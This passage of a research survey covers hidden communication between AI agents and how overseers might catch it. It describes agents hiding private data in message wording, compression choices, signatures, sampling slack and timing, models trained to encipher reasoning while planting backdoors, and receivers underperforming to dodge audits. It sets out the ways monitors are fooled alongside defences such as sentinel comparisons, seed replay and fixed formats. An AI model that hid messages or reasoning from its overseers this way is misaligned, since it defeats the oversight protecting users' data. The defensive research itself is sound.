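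Pandey and colleagues proved that this is the whole effect when the private bit and the fingerprints are evenly balanced. With k messages to choose from, the distance between the leaking and honest distributions is (1 − 2⁻ᵏ) times the honest messages' dependence on the private bit. Here the distance is 0.189, which limits any monitor of single messages to an AUC of 0.671. The informed monitor's 0.645 is close to that limit. Developers who teach honest agents to reveal less therefore also make a leaking agent harder to detect. If honest messages were only half as revealing, a monitor would need roughly four times as many messages to detect the selection. If they revealed nothing, no monitor without the private bit could detect it.

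The 0.972 also overstates how well the monitor would perform in use. At the threshold set in advance, the monitor caught 36 of 64 leaking groups of 16 messages and falsely flagged one of 64 honest groups. That false alarm rate, about 1.6 percent, would be far too high on a busy channel. The monitor also had the model's exact tokens and all 64 possible records, which a real overseer would not have.

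A second version of the sender removed even this trace by choosing messages whose distribution, for each route, almost exactly matched that of honest ones. The fingerprint matched the private bit in 97.72 percent of rounds, and routing accuracy was 98.95 percent. The informed monitor's AUC fell to 0.504 on single messages and to 0.540 on groups of 16, where the 95 percent interval includes 0.5. Only a monitor given both the fingerprint rule and the true private bit detected the leak, with an AUC of 1.000.

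This version has a weakness when the private fact stays the same, as a diagnosis would. If the sender encodes it in every message, the fingerprint never changes, and an overseer that knows the rule will notice within a few rounds. The sender can avoid this by encoding the fact once and behaving honestly afterwards. The experiment covers only one small model and one artificial task. As with couplings, the sender needs control over the software around the model, which a compromised program on the device would have.

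### Comparing two readers

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, mainly want to check the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. Nobody has a reference distribution of reasoning with no hidden content, because collecting one would require already knowing which samples hide something. They therefore measure how useful a message is, and to whom, rather than how it looks.

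The overseer first chooses a test task with known correct answers. It gives the task to the suspected receiver with and without the message, and records how much the message improves the receiver's score. It then repeats this with a sentinel, a trusted agent of similar ability that doesn't know any code the sender and receiver may share. The steganographic gap is the difference between the two improvements:

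gap = (receiver's score with the message − without it) − (sentinel's score with the message − without it)

Each agent's score is defined as the best that any decision rule available to it can achieve. Dividing the gap by the receiver's improvement gives a normalised gap, which is 0 if the message helps both agents equally and 1 if it helps only the receiver. If a message raises the receiver's accuracy from 50 to 90 percent and the sentinel's from 50 to 60, the gap is 30 points and the normalised gap is 30/40, or 0.75.

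The method requires that the overseer can replay the message to both agents and safely observe their answers before anyone acts on them. The payload must also have an effect during the test, because a receiver that stores it for later use will not show a gap.

The gap depends on how useful the hidden data is, not on how much of it there is. A single bit can produce a large gap if it settles an important decision. A long payload with no bearing on the test task produces none, so the audit would miss even a long watermark, which a provider hides in text to mark its origin.

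### What the gap measured in experiments

Current models are not very good at hiding their reasoning, so Anwar and colleagues simulated the problem. In the simplest experiment, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics problems. The same model then answered the problems as the receiver, using the original text, and as the sentinel, using a version with some of the words in Rot13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places. The reasoning raised the receiver's accuracy from 32 to 91 percent. With half of the words in cipher, it raised the sentinel's accuracy from 32 to 67 percent, a normalised gap of about 0.4. The gap was practically zero with plain text, and the sentinel gained nothing when every word was in cipher.

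A weaker sentinel, with 3 billion parameters instead of 14 billion, produced a gap of minus 19 points on plain text. It solved only 15 percent of the problems unaided but 93 percent when given the reasoning, so it had more to gain than the receiver. A hidden payload worth 19 points would have raised this gap to zero and gone undetected.

In another experiment, models learned to track a series of coin flips using code words such as "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. The model with the most code words gained 52 points of accuracy from its own reasoning. A sentinel that had learned none of the words gained about 4 points from the same reasoning, for a normalised gap of 0.92. One that had learned half of them gained 37, for a gap of 0.29. The gap also shrank when an ordinary sentinel had more time to reason, because it worked out the code more often.

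The most realistic test used GPT-4.1, which Anwar and colleagues trained to write its reasoning in a substitution cipher while it planted backdoors in programs. The task was to recover the secret input that triggers the backdoor. After 5,000 training examples, the receiver recovered the secret from 87 percent of its own texts. The untrained GPT-4.1 recovered it from 80 percent without knowing the cipher, probably in part because the cipher leaves numbers unchanged. GPT-5 recovered it from only 30 percent, but it often returned an empty reply, which Anwar and colleagues suspect was a result of its safety training. Because refusals count towards the gap just as failures to understand do, the low score doesn't show that the cipher was secure against the stronger model.

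Their largest figure also needs careful interpretation. The normalised gap with GPT-5 as sentinel reached its maximum of 1.00 after 6,000 examples, but by then the receiver itself recovered only 23.5 percent of the secrets, so the absolute gap had fallen from 56 to 23.5 percentage points.

The gap depends just as much on the choice of test task. Rot13 doesn't change digits, so a sentinel could still use a fully enciphered solution to answer difficult exam questions, and the gap was 2.5 points. Anwar and colleagues had also planted remarks in some of the texts, such as a statement that the model was being evaluated. When the task was to say whether a text contained such a remark, the same encoding produced a gap of 37 points.

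They also trained models to encode an applicant's nationality in summaries of loan applications, where nationality determined the correct decision. The six codes used features such as capital letters in headings or the choice between "employment" and "job". With the code, the receiver always made the correct decision. A sentinel trained on ordinary summaries did worse by 27 to 52 points, depending on the code. Part of the largest difference was spurious, since the sentinel was simply confused by an unfamiliar style. When it first rewrote the summaries in its own style, its accuracy on that code rose from 48 to 65 percent. (Anwar and colleagues used the same codes to test whether paraphrasing removes hidden content.)

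In another loan experiment, the model expressed the decision through the tone of the summary, which was positive for one nationality and negative for the other. The sentinel and the receiver could both read the tone, and each was right about 88 percent of the time, so there was no positive gap. By this definition the summary has no hidden content, although it carries information it was not supposed to.

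### What a zero gap leaves open

Anwar and colleagues proved two theorems about hidden payloads that produce no gap. Both assume that the receiver and the sentinel are equally good at using the open part of the message and differ only in the key.

The first concerns facts missing from the test. Suppose the test question has a yes-or-no answer, and the encrypted payload contains the right answer on even dates and the wrong one on odd dates. If the test covers both kinds of date equally but doesn't reveal the date, the receiver can decrypt the payload but still has to guess, so the gap is zero. Once the receiver knows the date, it can answer every question correctly, while the sentinel cannot. Any fact that is available in real use but not in the test could have the same effect. Anwar and colleagues mention one such fact, a model's awareness of whether it is being evaluated.

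According to the second theorem, for any finite list of test tasks there is a payload that affects none of them but still gives the receiver an advantage on some other task. For example, an overseer might test whether messages help the receiver guess a password, a bid and a diagnosis, while the payload contains a meeting time. Adding tasks to the list can improve the audit and never weakens it, because any payload missed by the longer list would also have been missed by the shorter one.

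A positive gap isn't proof of hiding either. Anwar and colleagues give an example in which the message is an honest but noisy measurement. The receiver interprets it correctly and is right 69 percent of the time, while a weak sentinel ignores it and is right half the time. They recommend using several sentinels, since a gap that persists with very capable ones is better evidence of hiding. The receiver may also deliberately answer badly to hide its advantage. It would have to do about as well as the sentinel to avoid suspicion, so the overseer can make this harder by not revealing which sentinel it uses.

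### Why the two results do not conflict

Anwar and colleagues say their method can detect perfectly secure steganography. Pandey and colleagues proved that an overseer who reads the messages sent to a fixed receiver learns nothing more by also watching the receiver. Both results hold because the overseers in the two papers know different things.

In the example with 16 routes, an overseer using the method of Anwar and colleagues would show a message to the receiver, ask it for the private bit and check the answer against the record. Pandey and colleagues withhold that record. Without it, the overseer would see the receiver answer 1 half the time, whichever agent wrote the messages, so the receiver's answers are evidence only when the overseer can compare them with the record.

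The steganographic gap might still be zero in this example. The extra bit is visible, so a sentinel that works out the convention will be right every time, just like the receiver. An overseer that checked only the difference between them would approve a channel that leaks a full bit per message. It should also check the sentinel's improvement from 50 to 100 percent accuracy, which reveals the leak. The steganographic gap measures how unequally a message informs two readers, whereas Pandey and colleagues measure how much it reveals about private facts.

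Questioning the receiver can help an overseer that has the correct answers. The monitor with an AUC of 1.000 had the private bits and knew the fingerprint rule. An overseer with only the bits would have to find the rule among all the ways of computing a bit from a text, and a good fingerprint function leaves no visible pattern to learn from. A receiver that already knows the rule can just apply it. Based on the distance of 0.189, a sentinel that relied only on what honest messages reveal would guess the private bit correctly at most about 69 percent of the time, so the gap between it and the receiver would be at least 31 points.

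The advantage is greatest when the sender and receiver share a key. Pandey and colleagues showed that in the balanced case, a sender with a fresh key bit for each message escapes detection even by an overseer that knows the private facts behind every message. Their result about receivers doesn't cover a receiver that uses this key, because it assumes that the overseer knows how the receiver responds to each message. Suppose the overseer can replay messages to the receiver together with its key, and the receiver answers as well as it can. The receiver will then identify the private bit almost every time while the sentinel can't, so the gap between them detects this hiding even though it is perfectly secure.

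Anwar and colleagues also prove that the classical theory is a special case of theirs. If the test task is to say whether a message is a stegotext, and the receiver always knows, the normalised gap equals 1 minus the total variation distance between covertext and stegotext. The gap is therefore largest when security is perfect. This result does not help an overseer find stegotexts, because the overseer would already have to know which messages are stegotexts to score the answers.

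*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026) proposes a related comparison for agents that trade in an auction. It puts an uninvolved agent in the partner's place and tests whether the wording of the messages influences the real partner's actions more than the outsider's. Because the comparison measures how strongly the wording influences each agent, it may not require an answer key, but the overseer still has to put a different agent in the receiver's place.

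### Who has the answers

A developer who tests agents before releasing them can have everything needed to measure the gap. The developer can invent the records, as Pandey and colleagues did, and so know every private bit, and can replay messages to either agent. The result applies to real work only if the agents behave the same way there, and an agent that recognises invented records could send its payloads only when the records are real.

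A company that runs both agents could log each message sent during real work along with what the sender had read. The log must come from software that the sender can't alter. The owner of the personal assistant can do less. A program on the owner's device could pair outgoing messages with the records already stored there, without disclosing those records to anyone. But the cloud agent belongs to somebody else, so the owner can't make it take a test. The cloud company could test its own agent but doesn't have the private facts needed to check the answers.

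When messages are compressed, the sentinel must also be able to decompress them. If only the receiver has the code table for the status reports, the normalised gap is 1 even for honest messages. With the table, the sentinel can read the reports as well as the receiver does, and any remaining gap is worth investigating. For a KV cache, the sentinel would probably have to be a copy of the receiver's model, without any prompt or training that might contain a hidden code.

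Even with all of this in place, rare payloads are hard to find because the gap is averaged over all messages. Suppose a sender hides a private bit in one of every 1,000 messages, and the receiver and sentinel otherwise guess independently. The receiver's advantage is 50 percentage points on the messages with a hidden bit and 0.05 points on average. The overseer would need about 8 million test messages for the difference to reach twice its standard error.

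## Can checking how a message was produced rule out a hidden payload?

According to Anderson and Petitcolas, Simmons's prisoners' problem came from a treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities. The sensors were to transmit certain facts, such as the number of missiles, but not others, such as their location. Under one plan, the Soviet Union would have counted American missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos were full.

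The host country is the overseer in this case. A sensor needs only about 10 bits to reveal which silo it is in, because 10 bits can distinguish 1,024 silos. The host can easily keep those bits out of an unsigned message because it knows what the sensor may report. It can work out the only correct message in advance and compare it bit for bit with the one the sensor sends. The overseer who has checked the disk can do the same with status reports.

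But the other country can't trust an unsigned message, because the host could replace it with a forgery. The sensor must therefore add a digital signature, which the host can verify but can't produce. Simmons discovered that such signatures could carry hidden bits of their own. Neither country ever used the scheme. According to the 2018 blog post *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol*, Simmons attributed this to its high cost, not to the flaw he had found.

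An overseer can check a message by recomputing it. If the check would accept any of k different messages, the sender can hide at most log₂ k bits by choosing among them, and nothing if k is 1. This limit holds even if the sender and receiver share a secret key, and the overseer doesn't need to know how the sender might hide a payload or how honest messages are distributed.

### Many encodings of the same data

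For compressed files, k can be very large. DEFLATE, the compression format used in gzip files, replaces a repeated phrase with a reference to an earlier copy, gives common symbols short codes and divides the data into blocks. The format specifies how to decode the result but leaves many choices to the compressor. If a phrase has already occurred in eight places within the distance DEFLATE allows, the compressor can refer to any of them, and that choice can convey 3 bits. In a file of 10,000 bytes, a second block can start after any of the first 9,999, which can convey another 13 bits and adds a few bytes to the compressed file. The gzip header also has a 32-bit field for when the original file was last modified, and the data decompresses correctly whatever that field contains.

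An overseer that only checks whether a file decompresses to the right data learns little about hidden content, because a format can have thousands of encodings for the same file. An ideal compressor would allow only one, since extra encodings waste the bits needed to distinguish them.

Requiring a fixed encoder prevents agents from hiding a payload in the choice between valid compressed files. The overseer decompresses the message, compresses the result again with an agreed program and rejects the message if any bit differs. It doesn't need to know the content in advance. The agents must use the same version and settings as the overseer, since two versions of a compressor can produce different but equally valid files, which would cause false alarms.

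*Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) applies the same idea to the structured messages that agents use to call tools. A small program checks each message before the receiver gets it, and accepts only one order of fields, one number format and one name for each tool. Without a fixed order, a sender could arrange ten fields in 3,628,800 ways, enough to hide almost 22 bits.

### Signatures and subverted encryption

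The treaty sensors had a similar problem, but the host couldn't recompute the signature to solve it because it wasn't allowed to have the signing key. Simmons called the hidden channel in a signature a subliminal channel. The Digital Signature Algorithm, a later US government standard, has one. To sign a message, the signer draws a fresh secret number, 160 bits long in the original version, and nearly every possible number leads to a different valid signature. A receiver that has the signing key can compute the secret number from the signature, so the signer can use that number as a payload, and the host would still find every signature valid.

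The sender can still pass a few bits to a receiver who lacks the signing key by signing the same message repeatedly until a signature falls into the right group, as the sender with the camera does with photographs. Sending ten bits, enough to identify a silo, takes about 1,000 attempts.

Some signature schemes, including one form of RSA, allow exactly one valid signature for each message and public key. The host can therefore verify the signature and know that the sensor could not have sent a different valid one for that message, even though the host can't produce signatures itself. A signer's promise to derive its secret number from the message by a fixed rule is not enough, because the overseer can't check this without the signing key.

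Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) worked on a modern version of the treaty problem in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. They proposed a device that would sit at the boundary of an AI data centre and send a foreign inspector hashes (short fingerprints) of the traffic. The operator must be sure that the device reveals nothing else. Since a hash is a fixed function of the data, the operator can compute every hash itself and compare it with what the device sends.

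Network traffic also needs some random values, and whichever side chose them could use them to signal. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, each side first commits to a number, which fixes the number without revealing it. Both sides then reveal their numbers, and the device combines them with XOR. The result is random if either number is, so neither side can control it. They suggest the same procedure for encryption keys, because a freely chosen key can also carry a payload.

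A sender using encryption may leak information without knowing it. *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway, 2014) studies attacks in which someone replaces a program's encryption algorithm with a subverted one. The ciphertexts look genuine to users but reveal their messages to the attacker.

Most encryption mixes a fresh random value into each message, so that the same text doesn't produce the same ciphertext twice. A subverted algorithm can encrypt a message several times and send a version whose one-bit label, computed with the attacker's key, matches the next bit of the user's key. This is much like the one-bit scheme of Hopper and colleagues. Each ciphertext leaks one bit, so 128 messages leak a 128-bit key.

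Bellare and colleagues showed that encryption without random values can resist a subverted algorithm designed to leak information to an attacker. The sender and receiver keep a counter instead, so that repeated messages still look different. Each combination of key, counter and message has exactly one valid ciphertext, and if the subverted algorithm sends anything else, the receiver can't decrypt it correctly. So if every ciphertext decrypts correctly, they are all genuine and the attacker learns nothing extra.

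*A More Cautious Approach to Security Against Mass Surveillance* (Degabriele, Farshim and Poettering, 2015) points out that this analysis implicitly assumes subverted ciphertexts never fail to decrypt, and that the defence fails if the assumption is even slightly weaker. For example, an attacker could make the algorithm misbehave only on a rare trigger, which ordinary tests would almost never include. An overseer with the key could catch this by encrypting every message itself and comparing the results, but it would miss the attack if it skipped the message that contained the trigger.

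### Replaying a language model

A language model's tokens are selected using random numbers that a program computes from a starting number, the seed. An overseer that knows the seed, the prompt, the model and its settings can therefore compute which text the model should have written.

Many systems use a sampling method called Gumbel-Max. The model gives each possible next token a score, and the software adds a random offset to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The offsets follow a distribution that makes the software pick each token with the probability the model assigned to it. The seed determines the offsets, so once it is set, the software can pick only one token.

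Checking a message against its sampling seed makes the perfectly secure methods based on couplings detectable, because the overseer expects one particular text instead of a distribution. Suppose "nearly" and "almost" are equally likely, and an encrypted bit determines which one the sender writes. That word will match the one the seed would produce half the time. The chance that 20 such choices all match is about one in a million.

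The sender must have no influence on the seed. If it could try 1,000 seeds and keep the most suitable text, it could hide about 10 bits, and the replay would still match. The overseer can prevent this by drawing the seed itself or by using a coin-flip protocol like that of Cankaya and colleagues. The overseer must also limit how often the sender can restart.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of this kind for a different threat, in which a hacked server smuggles out a model's parameters in its replies to users. A trusted log records each prompt, reply and seed, and a separate verification server replays a random sample of the replies.

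The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished reply into the model together and gets the scores for every position in a single pass, instead of generating the reply again token by token. Because the verifier always uses the text that the server actually sent, one different token doesn't throw off the rest of the comparison. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the speed of such a pass at 3 to 5 times that of normal generation. Replaying a reply to a short prompt should therefore take roughly a fifth to a third of the computing time needed to write it.

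Checking a sample takes even less computation. If 1 percent of messages carry a payload, 460 random checks have a 99 percent chance of including at least one. Rare payloads take many more checks to find. On the channel with ten payloads among a million messages a day, the overseer would have to replay about 37 percent of the traffic for the same chance.

### The slack that rounding leaves

Replay would be conclusive if two computers always produced the same scores, but they often don't. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. The order in which a graphics processor adds numbers can depend on its type, its software and how many other requests it is handling.

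These differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two have nearly equal scores. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a large model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the token with the highest score, and produced 80 different texts. In their own experiments on checking whether a provider runs the model it advertises, more than 98 percent of tokens matched when the verifier used the same seed. Where tokens differed, there were typically only two or three candidates.

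A verifier has to tolerate such differences, which gives a sender some room to hide data. Rinberg and colleagues calculated how much. For each position, their verifier estimates which tokens the given seed could have produced, allowing for rounding errors. If there are four such tokens, the sender can convey at most 2 bits there without sending an implausible token. The verifier also allows for a small share of implausible tokens and counts the bits they could carry. The total is an upper limit on how much data any method can hide, including methods not yet invented.

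They measured this limit on 500 prompts from a collection of real conversations, with replies of up to 500 tokens. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, the sender could still use less than 0.5 percent of the theoretical maximum. Stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. The paper gives the false alarm rate as 0.01 (1 percent) in its abstract but as 0.01 percent elsewhere.

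The 200-fold reduction is relative to the theoretical maximum of about 17 bits per token, which a sender could reach only by writing gibberish. It leaves half a percent of that, or a little under 0.1 bits per token. In tests by Qi and colleagues, payloads hidden in fluent English reached 1.81 bits per token before their repair, so the reduction is closer to 20-fold for a sender that already has to write normal text.

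A limit of 0.1 bits per token is a serious obstacle to stealing a terabyte, but it still allows up to 100 bits in a message of 1,000 tokens, which is more than enough for a password. Because the limit applies to each token, the total that can leak grows with the number of tokens written. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a data centre with 200,000 processors, each writing 2,000 tokens a second, could still leak 40 megabits a second, or a terabyte in less than three days.

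Rinberg and colleagues derive a tighter limit under stricter conditions. In their experiments, rounding left the choice of token open at only about 2 percent of positions. If the sender can choose between two tokens at each of these positions, it can hide about 0.02 bits per token, or one bit in every 50 tokens. This assumes the receiver doesn't know the seed, the random offsets for each token depend on the tokens before it, and the sender has no time to search through many possible replies. The researchers warn that a sender might find prompts that produce more near-ties than ordinary conversations do.

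Developers can reduce the slack by making the computation exactly repeatable. Cankaya and colleagues cite software released in 2026 by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, that gives the same result regardless of how many requests a processor handles at once, reportedly with little loss of speed. A verifier with the same hardware and software can then require an exact match. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary where providers use a mixture of machines.

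Exact repeatability matters even more when agents send internal states instead of text. The hidden steps in LatentMAS involve no random sampling, so an overseer with the same model and inputs can recompute the whole cache. But if the last bit of each number can differ between machines and the overseer ignores such differences, a hidden state of 4,096 numbers could carry up to 4,096 hidden bits, tens of thousands of times the room left in one written token.

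### Evidence from many replies

A sender that spreads a payload over many replies can keep its deviations small enough to look like rounding errors in any single reply. False alarms also build up if the overseer tests every reply separately. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent per token, about 5 percent of 500-token replies with no payload would contain at least one false alarm.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, combine the evidence from successive replies into a single number. It starts at 1, rises after a reply in which the wrong token won by a suspiciously wide margin, and stays the same or falls after other replies. The updates are set so that honest traffic does not raise the number on average. Like the bits saved by a compressor, the number rarely becomes large by chance. For honest traffic, the probability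 that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the overseer keeps watching. Allowing another 1 in 200 for errors in measuring honest traffic, the total probability of a false alarm is at most 1 percent.

When the sender didn't know the seed and hid 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, the method raised an alarm in every simulated run, typically after 6 to 14 replies. A sender that knew the seed was harder to detect because it could limit its deviations to places where two tokens were nearly tied. The table shows the results at the highest rate that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested for each model.

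| Model | Honest tokens that differ on replay | Hidden bits per token | Runs caught within 250 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 0.047 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 0.030 | 0% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 0.046 | 2% |

The method raised no false alarms in these tests. It failed on the two models whose honest replies varied most, because their rounding errors made it easier for the sender to hide a payload. Both models send each token through only some of their parts, and a tiny numerical difference may change which parts are used. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation, because four models are too few to test it.

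Honest replies from Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged about 280 tokens. At 0.030 bits per token, 250 replies of that length would carry about 2,100 hidden bits, enough for eight 256-bit encryption keys. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that such rates may make stealing a whole model too slow but do not protect small secrets. Their guarantee on false alarms holds only if later prompts, models and software resemble those used for calibration, so the overseer has to recalibrate after an update.

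They also tested the token-by-token classifier of Rinberg and colleagues, raising an alarm at the first token it placed in its most serious category. This rule raised false alarms in nearly every honest run of 250 replies and never detected the sender that lacked the seed, because that sender used only tokens the model ranked highly. Rinberg and colleagues had not proposed this rule, and had deliberately left open how to combine scores across tokens.

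### Proofs instead of replay

Replay requires access to the model and everything it read. A cryptographic proof of computation could remove that requirement. The sender would attach a proof that its message is the correct output of an agreed program, and the overseer could verify the proof without running the program. A zero-knowledge proof would also keep the private inputs hidden from the overseer.

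The published systems are far too slow for large language models. Karvonen and colleagues cite one from 2025 that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. For each token from a 13-billion-parameter model, a 2024 system needs 986 seconds for a preparatory step and 803 seconds for the proof. At that rate, a 2,000-token reply would take about six weeks.

Proofs are more realistic for small, fixed programs, such as an encoder or a format check. Tailor's system can attach to each agent message a proof that it follows the agreed rules, but this takes about 27.5 seconds per message. That might suit overnight work, but not a conversation. If the system proves only one message in six, the others take less than a millisecond each, but nothing guarantees that they follow the rules.

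In Tailor's comparison, a fixed message format without any proofs already reduced a decoder's advantage over guessing to zero. Proofs may still help against a sender that cheats in ways the test didn't include. But they can also open a new channel for hidden content, because zero-knowledge proofs normally contain random values that the sender chooses. The overseer should therefore verify each proof and remove it before passing the message to the receiver.

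### What recomputation cannot reach

A successful replay shows that the model produces the message from its inputs, but the model itself may be the source of the hidden content. If an overseer used the same seed to replay the GPT-4.1 that Anwar and colleagues had trained to write in a cipher, the overseer would get the same cipher text and find nothing wrong. Rinberg and colleagues explicitly exclude models that reveal their own parameters in their normal behaviour. Replay defends against altered software around a model, which couplings and similar methods need, but not against a code the model has learned.

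If the overseer replayed the prompt on a different model that it trusts, a bit-for-bit comparison would reject almost every message, because two models rarely produce the same words even when neither message contains a hidden payload.

A fixed encoder or message format also leaves the sender free to choose the content. Tailor proves that if a task has M acceptable plans and the sender can choose any of them, the choice can convey at least log₂ M bits. With 16 acceptable plans, that is at least 4 bits, however strictly the overseer controls the format. In his tests, a decoder did about 35 percentage points better than guessing on planning and negotiation tasks, but only about 2 points better on summaries.

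The overseer also needs to see all the inputs. If an agent has read a private health record, nobody can replay its message without that record. If the agent supplies the inputs itself, the overseer can't be sure they are genuine. The agent could supply a slightly altered copy of a web page, and its message would follow correctly from the false input. A trusted log of everything the agent reads prevents this, but a web page or another agent's message can still contain content that somebody else chose.

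Recomputation can't check timing either, because the same bits can arrive earlier or later. Cankaya and colleagues consider a fast connection that releases its traffic every 10 milliseconds. Up to 625,000 small packets fit into each interval, so the number of packets alone could convey about 19 bits per interval, or 1,900 bits a second. The order of packets from different conversations could convey far more.

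A sender can also signal by withholding a message, or cutting it short, and blaming a fault. The overseer can recompute the full message, but this doesn't reveal whether the fault was real. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 200,000 processors has about 96 genuine hardware failures a day. If a reply can be up to 8,000 tokens long, the point at which it stops can convey 13 bits, which is enough to identify a silo. A sender that faked failures at the normal rate could leak about 1,200 bits a day.

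## How far can rewriting and rationing messages limit hidden content?

Recomputing a message fixes its encoding but leaves the sender some choice over what to report and when. An active overseer can narrow those choices by rewriting messages before they arrive or limiting how many get through.

### Where to rewrite

The simplest way to interfere is to flip a few random bits in the hope of scrambling any payload. With compressed messages, this also ruins the honest content. In the code for unequal status reports, the most common report, A, is written as 0, the next, B, as 10, and the third, C, as 110. The message 0110100 therefore decodes to A, C, B, A. If the overseer flips the second bit, the message becomes 0010100, and the receiver gets five reports instead of four: A, A, B, B, A. A gzip file also ends with a checksum, so the receiver would normally reject the whole file after such a change.

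The payload may survive better than the reports, because a sender that fills its messages with ciphertext can add an error-correcting code.

The overseer therefore has to decompress the message, rewrite the content and compress the result with its own trusted program. The sender then can't signal by choosing among the many DEFLATE encodings of the same data. Unlike a bit-for-bit check, this causes no false alarms when the sender and the overseer use different compressor versions.

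A LatentMAS cache contains no text to rewrite. The overseer could require the agent to write text and let the receiver build its own cache from it, but that would lose most of the savings that made the cache attractive.

### A canonical task interface

Pandey and colleagues tested a very strict form of rewriting on their three-line incident messages, which give a fault, a severity and a summary. They put a small program, which they call a canonical task interface, between the sender and the receiver. It requires exactly one line that starts with "domain:" and one that starts with "severity:", each with one of its four listed values. It writes those two values in a fixed form and discards everything else, including the summary. If either line is missing, duplicated or invalid, it sends only the word REJECT.

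The receiver can now get only 17 different messages, one for each of the 16 routes plus REJECT. A message with K possible values conveys at most log₂ K bits, so each message here conveys at most 4.09 bits, whatever the sender does.

The receiver used only those two values, so its decisions were the same with and without the interface in all 57,344 comparisons. These included wrong decisions, which the interface can't correct because it has no access to the true route. But the interface did remove the leak, since the fingerprint of the leaking sender's messages matched the private bit 100 percent of the time before rewriting and 49.95 percent of the time after.

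A sender that doesn't care about the job could still exploit four bits per message by ignoring the incident and using the route itself as a code. Pandey and colleagues therefore derive a second limit from the routing-error rate ε, the share of messages that don't give the correct route. If the private bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 on every route, each message reveals at most 2ε bits about it.

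We can see why by giving the receiver the correct route along with the message and comparing it with a second receiver that gets only the correct route. The second receiver can only guess the private bit, so it is right half the time. The message adds information for the first receiver only when the route in it is wrong, so the first receiver is right at most 50 percent of the time plus ε.

The factor of two arises because a sender can reveal the bit with certainty while making an error only half the time. It reports a route correctly when the bit is 0 and wrongly when the bit is 1, so it reveals two bits per error on average.

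The leaking sender gave the wrong route in 115 of its 8,192 test messages, or 1.40 percent, so it could have leaked at most 0.028 bits per message. No receiver could have guessed the private bit correctly more than 51.4 percent of the time. A sender can leak more only by making more routing errors.

A key shared by sender and receiver doesn't raise the limit. For any particular key, the sender has some error rate, and the limit applies at that rate. Averaging over all keys gives 2ε again. The interface also needs no access to the sender's model, prompt or random seed, all of which recomputation requires.

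### What the interface costs

The limit of 0.028 bits covers a single private fact that is equally likely to be true or false. For everything else the agent knows, the limit is

h(ε) + ε log₂ (K − 1)

bits per message, or 0.163 bits in the test. The first term counts what a sender can convey by choosing when to make an error, and the second what it can convey by choosing among the 16 wrong outputs.

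A small leak adds up over many messages if the private fact, such as a diagnosis, never changes. At 0.028 bits per message, the limit reaches one bit after 36 messages and from then on guarantees nothing about that fact. The overseer also has to know the error rate, which requires an independent record of where each incident should have gone. Without one, the overseer can rely only on the limit of log₂ K.

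The main drawback is that agents can tell each other less. Technicians no longer get a summary to read, and Pandey and colleagues say their interface is not meant for receivers that need free text. A richer format lets agents say more but also raises the limit on hidden content. Ten fields with eight options each already allow 30 bits per message. The limit based on errors also assumes that each situation has one correct message, which is true of routing an incident but not of planning a project with 16 acceptable plans.

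### Paraphrasing free text

When agents have to explain something in prose, the overseer can have another model rewrite the explanation. An ideal paraphraser would keep the meaning and choose the wording independently of the original. According to Pandey and colleagues, Motwani and colleagues showed that semantic entropy, the uncertainty about what a message means, limits how much hidden information can survive this rewriting.

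Paraphrasing should work well against the undetectable coupling-based codes of Schroeder de Witt and colleagues. The receiver must recompute the probabilities behind each exact token, so most paraphrasers would make the rest of the payload unreadable by changing a few words near the start.

Other codes resist paraphrasing, as Anwar and colleagues note. They cite 2024 work by Mathew and colleagues in which hidden communication emerged when language models trained against an overseer. They then tested paraphrasing on the six codes that reveal a loan applicant's nationality. Two used the layout of the summary, two its wording and two its meaning. One of the codes based on meaning presented the same education and job as strengths for one nationality and as weaknesses for the other.

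For each code, a model rewrote 1,000 summaries with each of two prompts. The mild prompt was to keep every detail and standardise the style, and the aggressive prompt was to disrupt every possible hidden channel while preserving the meaning. Given the original summaries, the receiver made the correct loan decision every time.

| Code | Receiver correct after mild rewriting | Receiver correct after aggressive rewriting |
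|---|---|---|
| Capital or small letters in headings | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% |
| Invented risk categories | 100% | 95% |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% |

Guessing is right 50 percent of the time, so the mild prompt fully removed only one code. The aggressive prompt did better on layout and wording. But a receiver that scores 38 percent could reverse its answers and score 62 percent, so some of the signal may remain.

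The aggressive prompt also damaged honest content in 12 to 24 percent of the summaries, depending on the code. In one summary, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of $18,742, and in another, 12 years of employment became "a decade and a half". When Anwar and colleagues rewrote summaries that contained no code, a separate model's accuracy on applicants who should be rejected fell from 67 to 59 percent, because the rewriting tended to blur the figures that counted against them. If an agent has to pass on numbers, errors like these could be worse than the leak the rewriting is meant to prevent.

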